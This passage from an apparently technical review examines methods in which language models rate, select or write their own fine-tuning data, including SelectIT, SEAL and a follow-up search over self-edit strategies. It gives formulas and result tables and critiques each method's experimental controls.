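They did not try selecting questions with another model's assessments. The result for the 4-billion-parameter model is good evidence that a model's verdicts can predict training value, but it doesn't show that the verdicts have to come from the model being trained. An easy control would be to let each of the two Qwen models choose questions for the other. If the larger model improved as much on the smaller one's selection as on its own, a general sense of difficulty would be enough to explain the gain.

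### SelectIT

*SelectIT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier method, works without training the judge. It has models rate fine-tuning examples from 1 to 5 and lowers the ratings they give with little confidence.

1. The judge reads an instruction and its response, and the method records the probabilities of the tokens "1" to "5", rescaled to add up to 1. The most probable number, b, is the basic rating. The method multiplies it by the average gap between its probability and the others. With K possible ratings, this simplifies to

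$$S_{\text{token}}=b\cdot\frac{K\,P_b-1}{K-1}.$$

2. The judge repeats the rating with five differently worded prompts. The method divides the mean of the five scores by a number that grows with their standard deviation:

$$S_{\text{sentence}}=\frac{\text{mean}}{1+0.2\times\text{standard deviation}}.$$

3. Several judges do the same, and the method averages their scores, weighting each judge by its number of parameters.

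A rating of 4 becomes 3.5 if its probability is 0.9, and 2 if its probability is 0.6. The adjustment lowers uncertain ratings whether they are good or bad, so an example that the judge confidently gives the worst rating can outrank one that it hesitantly gives a good rating. For instance, a 4 with a probability of 0.3 becomes 0.5, while a 1 with a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.875.

LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters rated the examples in Alpaca-GPT4, a set of about 52,000 instructions with responses. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the two smaller models on the highest-rated fifth and averaged the results of six tests.

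| Training examples | LLaMA-2 7B | LLaMA-2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 34.1 | 44.2 or 44.7 |
| Random fifth | 34.1 | 45.1 |
| Selected by ChatGPT's ratings | 34.8 | 45.2 |
| Longest fifth | 35.5 | 47.1 |
| SelectIT | 36.2 | 47.1 |

(The paper gives two figures for the 13-billion-parameter model trained on all the examples.)

Choosing the longest examples worked as well for the larger model and gave two thirds of the gain for the smaller one. SelectIT also tended to pick long examples, along with ones that involve calculation, so much of its success may come from length, which can be measured without a judge. It's also unclear how much the second step's penalty for disagreement contributes. Increasing its weight from 0.2 to 0.8 lowered the smaller model's average from 36.2 to 34.4, and the paper reports no test without the penalty.

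Selection by ChatGPT's ratings is an imperfect control for using another model's judgement, because it also lacks SelectIT's multiple prompts and adjustment for confidence. SelectIT's better result could therefore come from its scoring procedure rather than from which model did the judging. The learners also contributed little to their own selections, since the 70-billion-parameter judge has 78 per cent of the weight and the 7-billion-parameter judge has 8 per cent. This weighting assumes that larger judges are better for every learner, but in the T5 experiments the best judge depended on the learner's size.

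The same selection also improved two models that did not do the judging, Mistral-7B by 1.5 points and LLaMA-3-8B by 1.6. The LLaMA-2 models gained 2.1 and 2.4 in that comparison. Their slightly larger gains might reflect something particular to LLaMA-2, but they also started from lower scores and may have had more to gain. The simplest explanation is that the ratings picked out examples that are useful to most models.

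Some newer methods have replaced untrained ratings with other signals, such as reversed in-context probing or the verdicts of a trained judge.

### Training a model to write its own training text

None of these judges learned from the results of training on the data it selected. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) adds that feedback in a method called SEAL. The model writes training text instead of selecting it, and is rewarded if training on that text improves its performance.

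In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B reads a passage from SQuAD and lists its implications. The researchers fine-tune a copy of the model on the passage and the list, then ask the copy questions about the passage without showing it the passage again. For each of 50 passages, they test five lists, repeating each test three times, and keep the best list. They then train the original model to write lists like these 50. One round takes 750 small fine-tuning runs, or about six hours on two H100 chips, and they run two rounds.

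The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 200 new passages when the model trained on one passage at a time and when it trained on all 200 together.

| Training text | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Passage | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and Qwen's text before reward training | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's text | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and Qwen's text after reward training | 47.0 | 43.8 |

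With one passage at a time, the text Qwen wrote before reward training raised the result by 6.2 points over the passage alone, and the text it wrote afterwards raised it by 13.5. Asking the model for implications without reward training therefore gave less than half of the benefit it could learn to provide.

That doesn't mean the model had hidden knowledge of what would help it. The original prompt asks for a list of implications and never mentions training, so it didn't tell the model to write useful training text. Zweiger and colleagues also tried other instructions, and changing the wording helped more than the reward training did.

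| Instruction | Before reward training | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| List implications | 39.7 | 47.0 |
| Write a long list of implications | 49.3 | 51.8 |
| Write a very long list of implications | 45.0 | 52.1 |
| Rewrite the passage in a few ways | 49.4 | 55.6 |
| Rewrite it as questions and answers | 37.3 | 48.7 |

Adding the word "long" to the prompt raised the score by 9.6 points without any reward training, while two rounds of reward training on the original prompt raised it by 7.3. In the example the researchers print, reward training also made the text much longer, so the original outputs may have scored lower largely because they were short. Reward training still improved every version of the prompt, by 2.5 to 11.4 points, so it taught the model something these instructions had not brought out.

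Qwen's lead of 0.7 points over GPT-4.1, the stronger model, could easily be chance on a test of 974 questions. GPT-4.1 also had only the original instruction, and it might have improved as much as Qwen did with a better one.

The only control text from another model came from GPT-4.1, which had no reward training on this task. To test whether Qwen had learned what helps Qwen in particular, researchers could reward GPT-4.1, or a close relative of Qwen, for writing text that improves Qwen. They could also train a different learner on Qwen's text. Zweiger and colleagues mention that a separate teacher model could write the text, but they did not try it. Until someone runs such tests, it is at least as plausible that Qwen learned to write text that helps models in general, since long lists of simple factual statements would probably help most models.

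In a smaller experiment, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct chose the settings of its own training. It saw examples of a visual puzzle and decided how to vary them, what learning rate to use and how many passes to make over the data. Before reward training, 20 per cent of its choices led to a correct solution, and afterwards 72.5 per cent did. One configuration designed by people solved all eight test puzzles, though the researchers had picked puzzles that could be solved this way. The model may have learned one good configuration for all the puzzles, which would require no knowledge of itself. This experiment had no control that used another model's choices.

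### Asking the model to design the text

Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, came closer to asking a model what would help it learn. Qwen3-8B had to write the instruction for producing its training text and choose the main training settings. As in SEAL, the researchers rewarded choices that improved the model's answers about a passage, but they left the passage out of the training text.

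Without examples, the model began with paraphrases, fill-in-the-blank exercises and questions, and later settled on metaphors, conditional statements and paradoxes. One of its instructions asks for comparisons such as "X is like a gear in a machine". After training on the results, it answered 26.3 per cent of questions correctly at first and 28.7 per cent after four rounds of reward training. With the human-written instruction to rewrite the passage, it answered 50.3 per cent correctly without any reward training.

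The model did better when the prompt included the two best and two worst instructions tried so far, starting with ones from the SEAL experiments. Its first attempt reached 4.4 per cent, largely because it set the learning rate too high. After two rounds it reached 45.1 per cent with an instruction to paraphrase the passage in several formats and then list implications, roughly a combination of the two best examples it had seen. Its results declined in later rounds.

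Cheong and colleagues did not ask another model to design training text for Qwen, so we can't tell from their results whether Qwen's ideas suited Qwen better than another model's would have. But Qwen's ideas were worse than a simple human one, so there is little sign that it had useful self-knowledge.

The newer study also failed to reproduce the benefit of reward training, which lowered the score for the human-written rewriting instruction from 50.3 to 40.7 per cent. In the SEAL experiments, it had raised the score for the same instruction. The rewritten passages became shorter and may have lost facts needed to answer the questions. However, the newer study used a different model, kept the old training settings and omitted the passage, so the cause is uncertain.

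In *The Frontier Must Grow* (November 2026), a model with 4 billion parameters proposes its own training problems, and a program interpreter supplies the correct answers. Training on these problems roughly doubled the model's accuracy on a new exam, but a control with matched data did not show that repeating the cycle of proposing and training itself helped. The gain may come from having many problems with reliable answers, whichever model proposes them.
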